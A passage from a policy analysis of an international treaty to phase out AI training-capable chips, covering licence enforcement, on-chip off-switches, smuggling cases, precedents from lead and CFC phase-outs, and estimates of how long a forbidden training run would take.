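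These percentages are per unit of service, not per physical chip. An inference-only chip that served as many users as five H100s could train at up to 5% of a single H100's speed and still meet the 1% limit.

The authority would have to measure e by giving the chip to experts who try to train models on it with any software they can write. The manufacturer's software would be a poor guide, because a government could write better programs. Writing such programs is also getting easier. Shan and colleagues describe how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote efficient low-level programs for running an unfamiliar type of model on Jalapeño without help from the company's specialists.

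The experts would also try to undo any restrictions. An unauthorised update might remove a limit that exists only in the chip's built-in software, but it cannot restore missing circuits. The authority should therefore certify the chip at the speed it reaches after these attacks. Certification should stay valid outside the exact test conditions, so the experts would have to try different group sizes and link arrangements.

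Reinforcement learning needs its own test. The experts would measure how quickly the chips can load new weights or adapters and how many tokens they produce between changes. They would also record how much writable memory is available for adapters and how much data each group of chips can exchange with others.

Some of the instruments already exist. Ansari notes that H100s have counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic over their links. These would be useful in a laboratory, where the testers control the chip. But they are meant for finding faults and are accessible through the chip's built-in software, so an owner might be able to falsify the readings once the chip is in a data centre.

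Even if one chip passes a test, that would not prove that the factory makes all the others the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors examine chip designs for hidden ways around the restrictions, then check a few random chips from the factory against the approved design. Manufacturers would resist this. Taalas, for example, keeps the details of its permanent memory secret even from journalists who cover chips. Inspectors would need access to those details under strict confidentiality.

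The authority would also have to repeat the tests as training methods improved. If methods improve threefold each year, as assumed earlier, the limit on e has to fall from 1% to about 0.3% after one year and 0.1% after two. A chip that barely passed in the first year would fail in the second, after its owner had installed it. The authority could set a much stricter limit from the start, or it could let certificates expire, in which case some of the replacement chips would come to need licences.

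## Whether expired licences can be enforced

A GPU does not stop working when its licence expires. The treaty authority would have to identify the chip, find it, and make sure its owner had switched it off or handed it in. Some tools for this are already in use, and others exist only as designs.

Ansari rates 20 tools of this kind on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that a working version exists, "near-term" that the tool needs engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" that it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" that it is only a concept. These are the ratings that matter most for a licence:

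| Stage | Tool | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Register of individual chips | Near-term |
| Location | Signal-delay checks in software | Near-term |
| Location | Checks built into tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Inspection | Visits to data centres | Currently deployable |
| Renewal | Licence enforced by the chip itself | Requires R&D |
| Renewal | Cryptographic approval by several parties | Speculative |

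### Registering the chip

New chips would be fairly easy to register. TSMC makes almost all of them, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, so inspectors could record each chip at a few factories.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. On the earlier assumptions, a million H100-equivalents in one place could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks, though the untraced chips are probably spread over many sites.

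The authority could know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI has located only 15% of the stock, because it looked only for large sites. The authority would therefore need declarations from owners, as under MIRI's draft treaty, and would compare them with the manufacturers' sales records. If Nvidia had sold a company 50,000 GPUs and the company declared 48,000, the company would have to account for the other 2,000.

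Serial numbers are easy to copy, so inspectors need a better way to identify a chip. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory. An inspector can send the chip a random number, and the chip's signed reply shows that it holds the right key.

### Checking its location

The same exchange can show roughly where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the random number and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance d from the server cannot exceed

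d = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the time until the reply arrives. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

An owner could delay the chip's replies, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that this only makes the location uncertain, and the authority could then assume the worst. The more serious weakness is that an owner who could copy the chip's secret key to a second chip could have the second chip answer from the approved site while the original ran elsewhere. Location checks are also too coarse to distinguish two data centres in the same region, so they could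 help enforce a country's quota but could not confirm that a chip is at the site named on its licence.

The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress is considering, would impose a similar requirement on exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could meet the rules. Nvidia has not said so in writing. The act is one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the committee's chip measures (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*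 (2026)). A treaty would also have to cover chips inside the United States, where most of them are.

### Smuggling under export controls

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smuggling was happening (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026).

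Prosecutors have brought several large smuggling cases. In March the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China (Sputnik, *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*, 2026). In August Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over a scheme involving 130 Nvidia B300 servers (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). In October American authorities arrested the owner of a Californian company accused of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

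These are still allegations, but the amounts are large enough to matter to a treaty. At $40,000 per H100, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,500 chips, roughly a quarter of the 240,000 that could complete Grok 4's training run in two months.

On 8 December prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, along with a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and a third man. Shao allegedly paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and its customers, and arranged for the servers to be shipped to China (Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026)). He allegedly hid the real buyers behind companies he owned. After the real servers had left, the smugglers allegedly showed American inspectors replicas (The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026)).

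A chip authority would therefore have to record every resale and require chips to authenticate themselves, because counting boxes would not be enough. Huang told the Senate that the leaks probably came from a "customer's customer's customer", whom Nvidia could hardly monitor. Under a licence market, that customer would need the authority's approval before receiving a chip.

Smuggling may be less common than these cases suggest. Ansari cites the researcher Haydn Belfield, who writes that most assessments find little diversion of chips. China also has no duty to enforce American export controls, whereas a treaty would require it to look for smuggled chips. That would help against private smugglers, but not if the Chinese government were the buyer.

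### Inspecting the site

Inspectors do not need to test every chip in a large data centre. If a share f of the chips has no valid licence, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips at a site are unlicensed, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That chance is nearly the same whether the site has 50,000 chips or 500,000. If only 0.1% are unlicensed, inspectors would have to test about 3,000 chips to have the same chance of finding one.

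Sampling works only if inspectors can choose from every chip on the site and arrive before anyone can move the illegal ones. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the American bill on this point. The version that a House committee passed in March lists "periodic" audits as one acceptable safeguard and does not require them to be random or at short notice. In a licence market, inspectors would also have to return after each expiry date, which would be every quarter at a site with staggered licences.

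### A licence that the chip enforces

Inspectors would have less to do if a chip stopped by itself when its licence expired. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how this could work. Designers would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip, and each would control some simple operation that the chip cannot do without. The licence would work in five steps:

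1. When the chip is switched on, every block starts with a usage allowance of zero and blocks its part of the chip.
2. Each block generates a new random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authority checks that the chip's licence is still valid, then signs the number with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
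5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip again.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old permission. The chip stops if it receives no new permission, so the authority does not need to send an "off" signal, which an owner could block by disconnecting the chip.

A licence could carry an end date instead of an allowance, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner could not turn back. A chip that counts its operations doesn't need such a clock if each allowance is small. At its peak speed, an H100 performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. If each allowance covered that amount, a chip running at 40% of its peak would need a new one every two and a half days. After the licence expired, the authority would refuse the next request, and the chip would stop once it had used up its last allowance.

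Small allowances would also help against a breakout. They would not show whether chips were being used for training or inference, but if inspectors discovered a three-month training run in its second week, the authority could stop the chips within days.

The extra circuits would add little to a chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Petrie assumes about 1,000 blocks per chip and two permissions per block each day. For 10 million chips, the authority would have to sign 20 billion permissions a day, or about 230,000 a second, which ordinary servers could do.

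Control of the signing key would be a harder problem. *Resourced Authority* (2026) treats whoever holds that key as the real governing authority. If only the United States held it, the American government could shut down every licensed chip in China. The treaty could instead require signatures from, say, any three of five key holders. But if China and the United States each insisted on a veto, either could still stop the other's chips by refusing to sign.

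According to Ansari, nobody has built such a system or settled what should happen when one party fails to respond. An attacker who stole enough keys could unlock any number of chips, and if the authority lost its keys, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

### Why chips already sold are harder to cover

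Parts of such a system are already on the market. The H100 checks that its built-in software has a valid signature before it starts, and it can prove to a remote computer which software it is running. Intel sells licences, called Intel On Demand, that unlock extra features on some of its processors. But Ansari reports that the H100's security features were designed to protect customers who share a cloud computer, and do not protect the chip from an owner with physical access.

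Nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip, so for GPUs already in service the authority would have to rely on an update to the built-in software. Petrie has proposed this as the quickest route, but warns that skilled attackers might defeat it at a single point, whereas on a new chip they would have to defeat thousands of separate blocks. Inspectors would also have to confirm that owners had installed the update and had not removed it.

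Hardware controls would probably come too late for a five-year phase-out. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that another 4 years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. By then the cap would have reached zero, and a treaty that stops the production of training-capable chips would leave few new ones to carry the controls. The controls would be more useful in inference-only chips, where they could limit how often owners load new weights, or in a treaty that lets owners keep their GPUs.

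The controls would also have to withstand tampering by governments, which Ansari distinguishes from companies and well-funded private groups. A state could alter individual chips in a specialised laboratory, but altering thousands this way would be impractical. A hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip in a production run. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. Ansari argues that the controls need not be unbreakable if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. The risk of detection would deter a government that wanted to cheat in secret, but not one that had decided to break the treaty openly.

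### After the licence expires

People would have to enforce expiry for the first GPUs in the phase-out. Koopmanschap and Barten think this can be done at declared sites, because the operator can cut power to all the chips from one place and inspectors can check that they stay off.

Under the illustrative schedule, owners have to retire 500,000 units each quarter. If each unit is one H100, inspectors have to receive about 5,500 chips a day. They would verify each chip's identity, remove the chip from the register and watch a machine shred it. Without the identity check, an owner could hand in a replica, collect the deposit and sell the real chip.

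Sealed storage would be quicker to arrange and easier for governments to accept, because they could get the chips back if the treaty failed. But seals and cameras only reveal that someone has removed a chip. After two years, the stores would hold 4 million units, which could complete Grok 4's training run in under four days if a government put them all back into service.

Slowing expired chips would not be enough either. Under one design Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Ten million H100s slowed this way would still have the combined computing power of 100,000 H100s running normally.

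### Chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: stopping misuse at monitored sites, making sure that new chips go only to those sites, and finding hidden chips. They reviewed eight proposals and found that these mostly address misuse at monitored sites. They expect finding hidden chips to become unmanageable before the other two problems do, as dangerous training needs fewer chips.

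Larger data centres are easier to detect. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One image classifier found every site above that size in its test and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units similar to those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

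Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Grok 4's training run would take about four years with 10,000 H100-equivalents and 144 days with 100,000. These limits are uncertain because the 10-megawatt figure is based on a single study and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

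A chip with an expired licence is easier to deal with than a hidden chip, because the authority knows which chip the licence covered, where it was and who is responsible for it. Undeclared chips have no licence, so expiry does not affect them.

### The burden under each approach

Inspectors would have to look for hidden chips under all three approaches. Their other duties differ:

| Task | Falling cap | Immediate removal | Control of use |
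|---|---|---|---|
| Match chips to valid licences | Until the cap reaches zero | No | No |
| Record resales and moves | Yes | No | Yes |
| Check what chips are running | Until the cap reaches zero | No | As long as the chips exist |
| Supervise destruction | Spread over five years | All at once | Mainly broken chips |
| Test inference-only chips | Yes | Only if the treaty allows them | No |

The falling cap requires the most record-keeping. The five-year schedule involves 18 million licences, with 10 million issued on the first day and 8 million sold later, and every resale adds another record. Computers can handle that many entries, but making sure the entries match real chips is harder, because a legal market lets smugglers pass off illegal goods as legal ones, as they did with ozone-depleting refrigerants. The authority could make such fraud harder by requiring an identity check at both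 ends of each sale.

Immediate removal would make forged papers useless, because no GPU would be legal. But to destroy 10 million chips in the first year, inspectors would have to process about 27,000 a day, five times as many as under the falling cap. Owners would also have to store their chips safely until inspectors could process them.

Controlling how chips are used requires fewer records than a licence market because nothing expires, but it depends on compute-use audits, which reveal far more about a company's business than serial numbers do. The falling cap also relies on audits, but if the audits proved unreliable, the authority could still enforce licence expiry dates by having operators cut the power.

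## Gradual phase-out or immediate ban: past cases and a risk calculation

Governments have used falling, tradable quotas to phase out several harmful products, notably lead in petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals. These cases provide evidence on how well companies comply, what the cuts cost and whether governments keep to a schedule. How quickly training-capable chips have to be phased out depends instead on how long a breakout would take.

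### Lead in American petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s as a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. The lead harmed children's brains and raised adults' blood pressure. It also ruined catalytic converters, so cars fitted with them needed unleaded petrol from the 1975 model year. Leaded petrol would therefore have died out as drivers replaced their old cars. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sped this up with limits on refineries:

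| In force from | Limit for large refineries (grams of lead per gallon) | Trading between refineries |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 across all petrol, with an easier first year for some | No |
| November 1982 | 1.1 in leaded petrol | Yes |
| July 1985 | 0.5 in leaded petrol | Yes |
| January 1986 | 0.1 in leaded petrol | Saved credits only |
| January 1988 | 0.1 in leaded petrol | No |
| January 1996 | Lead banned | No |

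Under the trading rules, a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference as credits. In 1985 it could also save credits for the next two years, when the limit would be much lower. Traded credits covered about 7% of the lead in the third quarter of 1983 and more than half by the second quarter of 1987. Stavins (1998) estimates that trading saved $250 million a year.

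Together, the limits and the replacement of old cars achieved by 1981 what replacing cars alone would have achieved around 1987. A chip cap would likewise force out machines that would otherwise take years to wear out. The EPA forecast benefits of $7.8 billion for 1986, against costs of $608 million. Three quarters of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, but the other benefits were still about three times the costs.

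The programme nearly ended before trading began, because the Reagan administration planned to relax the limits and most refiners at first supported this. But some large refiners had already invested in making petrol with less lead, and they realised that strict rules would give them an advantage over competitors that had not. Trading then gave small refineries a way to comply without buying expensive equipment. According to *Leading the Charge*, a history of the programme, trading mattered more because it helped win agreement on strict rules than because it saved money.

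Trading also made enforcement harder. The limit was a ratio of lead to petrol, so large service stations could earn credits by diluting leaded petrol with alcohol. The EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries, but by early 1986 it was also receiving them from about 600 businesses that blended petrol this way, and many of the reports contained mistakes. Some companies claimed credits for petrol they had never made, and these false credits could pass through several buyers before anyone noticed. The EPA proposed $17.8 million in penalties up to the end of 1986. In 1987, after it started auditing suspect companies, it proposed more than $54 million.

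A chip authority would avoid the dilution problem by fixing the number of licences, but it would need auditors from the first day. When the EPA (1996) banned the remaining lead in petrol, it credited the phase-out's success to "aggressive enforcement" as well as to trading and saved credits.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with modest cuts. According to a Clinton White House document, it froze production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, at 1986 levels by 1989 and required a 50% cut by 1998. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years. Governments then tightened the schedule twice, and rich countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports that countries have now phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances.

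The United States gave CFC producers tradable allowances and, as Stavins notes, met its targets ahead of schedule. Trading may have had little to do with this, because Congress also taxed the chemicals. *CFC Phaseout*, by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, gives the tax as $1.37 a pound in 1990, about twice the price of the product itself. Stavins calls the effect of trading unclear.

Substitutes mattered more in the CFC phase-out. In late 1986, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users dropped its opposition to international limits on CFCs. In March 1988, six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the leading producer, Du Pont, announced that it would stop making them. The treaty seems to have encouraged companies to develop substitutes, and a published schedule for phasing out training-capable chips would similarly have to encourage them to develop inference-only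 chips.

Cost forecasts for the CFC phase-out were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, although people often cite it as proof that phase-outs cost less than industry fears. *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) compares the forecasts with later market prices. Forecasts from 1986 were far too high for the two main CFCs and slightly too low for a third. Forecasts from August 1988, after the treaty had raised hopes for substitutes, were too low. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) examines 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and finds that the cost forecast was too high for 12 and too low for 6. A treaty authority should therefore not count on inference-only chips being cheaper than expected.

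### HFC refrigerants

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many ozone-depleting refrigerants, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Under a law passed in December 2020, the United States is cutting their production and consumption by 85% by 2036, according to EPA's *HFC Allowance Allocation and Reporting*. The EPA started with a 10% cut in 2022, and The National Law Review lists the later limits on consumption:

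| Period | Share of baseline | Limit (million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 90% | about 272 |
| 2024–2028 | 60% | 181.5 |
| 2029–2033 | 30% | 90.8 |
| 2034–2035 | 20% | 60.5 |
| From 2036 | 15% | 45.4 |

Two of the American rules would suit a chip treaty. Each company's free allowances depend on its three best years between 2011 and 2019. Those years were over before Congress passed the law, so no company could gain a larger share by rushing to import more. The EPA (2025) also states that an allowance "does not constitute a property right". A similar clause would help a chip authority shrink the cap without compensating licence holders.

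The hardest American cut, a halving in 2029, is still to come, and there are already signs of pressure. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) revised separate rules on which products may use HFCs, less than three years after the agency issued them.

The European Union started its cuts in 2015 and plans to reach zero by 2050. The quota is about 43 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent a year for 2025 and 2026, and falls to about 22 million in 2027 and 9 million in 2030. Companies used to get their quota free, but since 2025 they have had to pay €3 per tonne. A kilogram of R-410A, a common air-conditioning refrigerant, counts as about 2.1 tonnes, so the quota for it costs a little over €6. The EU sets this charge instead of holding auctions, so it may be well below what the quota is worth to a company.

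Smugglers have exploited the shortage. Prices of some refrigerants rose several-fold around the large European cut of 2018, and cheap illegal cylinders soon arrived from outside the EU. In 2021 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that illegal trade equalled 20–30% of legal trade. Refrigerants are also smuggled into the United States, on an unknown scale, and the EPA issued an alert about illegal imports in December 2024, according to ACHR News' *EPA Issues Enforcement Alert for Illegal Import of HFCs* (2024).

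### A carbon cap set too high

The EU's early carbon market had a surplus of allowances because governments handed them out before they had accurate figures for companies' emissions. According to the Environmental Defense Fund and the International Emissions Trading Association (2013), only a few countries issued fewer allowances than their companies needed.

Traders did not know about the surplus at first, and in early 2006 prices were so high that energy-intensive industries demanded an end to the scheme. The price collapsed in April, when the first verified emissions figures revealed the surplus. High licence prices would therefore not prove that a chip cap was tight, because until inspectors had finished counting the chips, bidders might share the authority's mistake about how many there were.

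The market recovered once governments promised a tighter cap. *Which Lessons Have We Learned from the 2005-2007 Trial Phase* (Ifri, 2007) reports that in September 2007 an allowance cost about 10 cents, while one for delivery in December 2008, under the next cap, cost about €20. A chip authority that set its first cap too high could also correct it, but would lose one or two years of a five-year schedule.

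### Where chips differ

The chemical phase-outs limited what companies could make or import each year. Owners did not have to hand in cars that ran on leaded petrol or refrigerators that contained CFCs. The nearest equivalent for chips is a ban on production alone, which would leave tens of millions of existing chips working for years. The past cases are therefore better evidence on whether substitutes will become available than on whether owners will give up working machines.

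Chip smuggling would also do more damage than HFC smuggling. If illegal trade adds 20% to the supply of HFCs, their contribution to warming rises by about 20%. But a government that hid 1% of the world's chips could complete a very large training run within months.

Hidden chips are also harder to detect than banned CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. Scientists could detect and trace these emissions because the gas spreads through the atmosphere and shows up in air samples taken far away. A small hidden data centre would not give off a signal like this.

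Lastly, ozone loss is slow, and countries that miss a target can make up for it later. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, reports that the weather made the ozone hole larger in 2026 but that the long-term recovery is still on track. But a single forbidden training run could produce a dangerous model, and no later cut in chip numbers would undo that.

### How long a breakout would take

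Rearranging the formula for the size of a training run gives the length of a breakout:

t = C / (N × s × u)

Suppose the forbidden run needs 10^27 FLOP, about twice as much as Grok 4's. With the earlier figures of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% use, each H100-equivalent performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The run then takes 29 million chip-days, which a government could divide among all the chips it controls:

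| Chips in service (H100-equivalents) | Time for the run (days) | Gain over the previous row (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.9 | – |
| 8 million | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 6 million | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 million | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 million | 14.5 | 7.2 |
| 1 million | 29 | 14.5 |
| 500,000 | 58 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 289 | 231 |

The time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so the first cuts add little protection and the last ones add the most. Retiring the first 8 million chips adds less than 12 days, while retiring another 1.9 million adds 275 days.

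If other states need 60 days to detect and stop a breakout, the stock has to fall below about 480,000. That is twice the earlier threshold because the run is twice as large. Under the five-year schedule, the cap would fall to that level only about three months before reaching zero.

### When the assumptions change

The calculation assumes that one government can use every chip in the world for a single run. In practice, a government would control only some of them. China, with 10% of 10 million chips, would need 29 days for the run instead of three.

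Nobody has trained a model on anything like 10 million chips. Past some point, extra chips spend most of their time waiting for one another. If engineers could use at most 1 million chips in one run, the run would take 29 days whether the world had 10 million chips or 1 million. Retiring the first 9 million chips would then add no warning time, although it would reduce the number of runs a government could do at once.

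Other changes move the threshold in both directions:

| Assumption | Run with 10 million chips (days) | Run with 1 million chips (days) | Stock at which the run takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.9 | 29 | 480,000 |
| Slow links cut use to 10% of peak | 12 | 116 | 1.9 million |
| Engineers first need two weeks to connect the chips | 17 | 43 | 630,000 |
| Inference-only chips help with reinforcement learning | 1.8 | 18 | 310,000 |
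| Better methods cut the run to 10^26 FLOP | 0.3 | 2.9 | 48,000 |
| A dangerous model needs 10^28 FLOP | 29 | 289 | 4.8 million |

The result depends most on the size of a dangerous training run, which nobody knows. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a thousandth of the amount assumed here, and 10 million chips could reach it in about four minutes. The MIRI draft cites an estimate of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from early 2025. The same chips could do that much computation in 17 minutes. A run at MIRI's limit would take a government at least 14 days only if it had no more than about 2,000 chips. If MIRI's limit is right, a falling cap provides almost no warning until it reaches zero, and the treaty has to rely on inspectors and limits on research.

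If training methods keep improving threefold a year, as assumed earlier, the stock has to shrink by two-thirds each year just to keep the breakout time constant. Starting from 10 million chips, that means 3.3 million after one year, 1.1 million after two and 370,000 after three. A straight-line schedule reduces the stock much more slowly than this until its last months.

Undeclared chips limit the protection that any cap can provide. If a government has 200,000 hidden chips, its training run will never take longer than 145 days, even after the last licence expires. With more than 480,000, it could always finish in under 60 days.

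### What a ban would cost in lost service

An immediate ban would remove the GPUs before inference-only chips could replace them. If manufacturers delivered those chips at the pace in the earlier five-year example, users would lose the work of all the GPUs that the falling cap would have left running. The loss would total 25 million unit-years, where one unit-year is one H100-equivalent serving users for a year.

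The loss comes to $250 billion at the earlier illustrative figure of $10,000 a year after running costs. A ban that also closed the chip factories, as Krueger proposes, would cost more because it would leave no substitutes. Adding $5,000 a year for each unit of inference-only capacity that nobody could build would bring the total to about $530 billion over five years.

These figures are probably too low because they measure what operators earn, and many users would pay more than the current price to keep a service. At the start of a ban, users would also lose the most valuable services along with the least valuable.

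Even under a ban, a government could seize chips that were waiting to be destroyed. If inspectors needed a year to destroy 10 million chips, the stock would fall below 480,000 after about 11 months, compared with four years and nine months under the falling cap. The ban would therefore avoid about 3.8 years of exposure to a fast breakout, at a cost of about $66 billion for each year avoided.

Suppose a successful breakout would do $100 trillion of damage, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. The ban would be worth its cost if the yearly chance of such a breakout while the chips remained was above roughly 1 in 1,500. If the ban also caused a recession that cost $2 trillion, that chance would have to be above 1 in 170. Anyone who expects a breakout to cause human extinction would put the damage much higher and accept a ban at a much lower probability.

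The comparison also depends on whether governments would sign. Over 20 years, the falling cap would keep the stock below the threshold for about 15 years, and the ban for about 19. Leaving aside the lost service, the ban offers more expected protection only if governments are at least 80% as likely to adopt it as they are to adopt the falling cap.

### Comparing schedules

There are options besides a ban and a five-year straight-line phase-out. The table compares five plans under the same assumptions about demand and substitutes. "Years exposed" means the time until a 10^27 FLOP run takes at least 60 days.

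| Plan | Chips allowed at the end of years 1, 2, 3 and 4 (millions) | Years exposed | Extra service lost (million unit-years) | Cost of that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line over five years | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Straight line over four years | 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 3.8 | 5 | $50 billion |
| Early steep cuts over five years | 4, 2, 1, 0.4 | 3.9 | 12.6 | $126 billion |
| Ban with 300,000 exempt chips | 0.3 throughout | About 1 | 23.5 | $235 billion |
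| Full ban | 0 | About 1 | 25 | $250 billion |

Steep early cuts shorten the exposure by about 11 months, but ending the straight-line phase-out a year early does the same at less than half the cost. The early cuts remove millions of useful chips at a point when each removal adds only seconds of warning. The date on which the stock passes the threshold matters most. The benefit drops sharply at that threshold, which is why Weitzman's comparison favoured a cap late in the schedule.

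Steep cuts are better if the schedule might stall. Suppose governments suspend it at the end of year four. On the steep path, 400,000 chips remain and a breakout takes 72 days. On the five-year straight-line path, 2 million chips remain and a breakout takes about two weeks.

A ban with exemptions could keep GPUs for uses where nothing can replace them, such as unusual scientific models. Exempting 300,000 chips, only 3% of the starting stock, would protect some of the most valuable work, and a breakout would take 96 days. With 500,000 exempt chips, a breakout would take just under 60 days, so the treaty should fix the total number before anyone applies for an exemption.

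The ozone treaty shows how an exemption can go wrong. It exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape into the air. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that emissions from industry are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Exemptions for chips should therefore expire unless inspectors confirm that the assumptions behind them still hold.

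### Training before the cap takes effect

Companies and governments would have a strong reason to train as much as possible before a treaty took effect. CFC producers may have behaved similarly. World production fell by about 3.5% a year from 1974 to 1982, then grew by about 6% a year from 1983 to 1987, while governments were negotiating. The CFC treaty would set each country's cuts as a percentage of its past production, so a country that produced more could keep more.

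Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, estimate that producers made about 200,000 extra tons in the years before the treaty because they expected it. In their model of how American and foreign producers responded to each other's output, American producers became less aggressive over time and foreign producers became more so. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the model has few data points and foreign producers may simply have been taking customers from American ones.

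Even if the estimate is right, the extra CFCs were only about 1% of all those ever made. Rushed training could matter far more. If governments announced a treaty a year before it took effect and developers used a fifth of 10 million chips for training, they could perform 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is enough for 25 of the forbidden runs described above, or one run 50 times the size of Grok 4's. Developers could keep using the resulting models on inference-only chips after the last GPU was gone.

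The best remedy is to limit training from the day governments sign, before anyone has counted the chips or held an auction. Inspectors could start with the largest sites, where the biggest runs would have to take place. Negotiations would still give developers some warning, and talks about a full ban might cause a greater rush to train than talks about a slow phase-out. Basing quotas on past records would not discourage training.

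Petrol refiners, by contrast, had an incentive to cut lead before they had to, because they could save the credits. In 1985 they saved credits for 10.6 billion grams of lead, more than the EPA had forecast. A chip authority should not let owners save licences, but it could refund a larger deposit to those who retire their GPUs early.

### Pressure to postpone the last cuts

Governments have often delayed phase-outs. The EPA first scheduled limits on lead in gasoline for 1975, then postponed them until 1979. In 1985, its economists found that a complete ban in 1988 would add $193–635 million in benefits and $149 million in costs. The agency still waited until 1996 to ban leaded gasoline because it worried that older engines needed a little lead.

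That delay did limited harm, since refiners were using less than 1% as much lead as before. A similar delay with chips could defeat the purpose of the treaty. If governments stopped the phase-out with a tenth of the starting stock left, they would have accepted 90% of the disruption, and a breakout would still take only 29 days. Completed closures can also be reversed, as when Germany returned retired coal plants to the market in 2022.

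By contrast, governments brought the end date for CFCs forward because the science had become more alarming and producers had substitutes to sell. Large refiners similarly defended the lead limits once they had invested in meeting them. A chip phase-out would need similar support from manufacturers of inference-only chips, who would lose sales if GPUs stayed in service. Nvidia might support the last cuts if it led the market for inference-only chips, but oppose them if its own were late.

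The treaty could also make postponement harder. A delay might require a new vote every three months, and the cap would start falling again if a vote failed. Member states could agree in advance to ration AI services if substitutes were late, so that a shortage would not automatically be a reason to keep the GPUs.

### Which beliefs favour which option

A ban is the best choice for someone who thinks a breakout is fairly likely within five years and that inspectors can find nearly all the chips. Krueger's view that political will may be brief also supports a ban. The argument for a ban is weaker if a government could hide half a million chips, because users would then bear the ban's full burden without it ensuring 60 days' warning.

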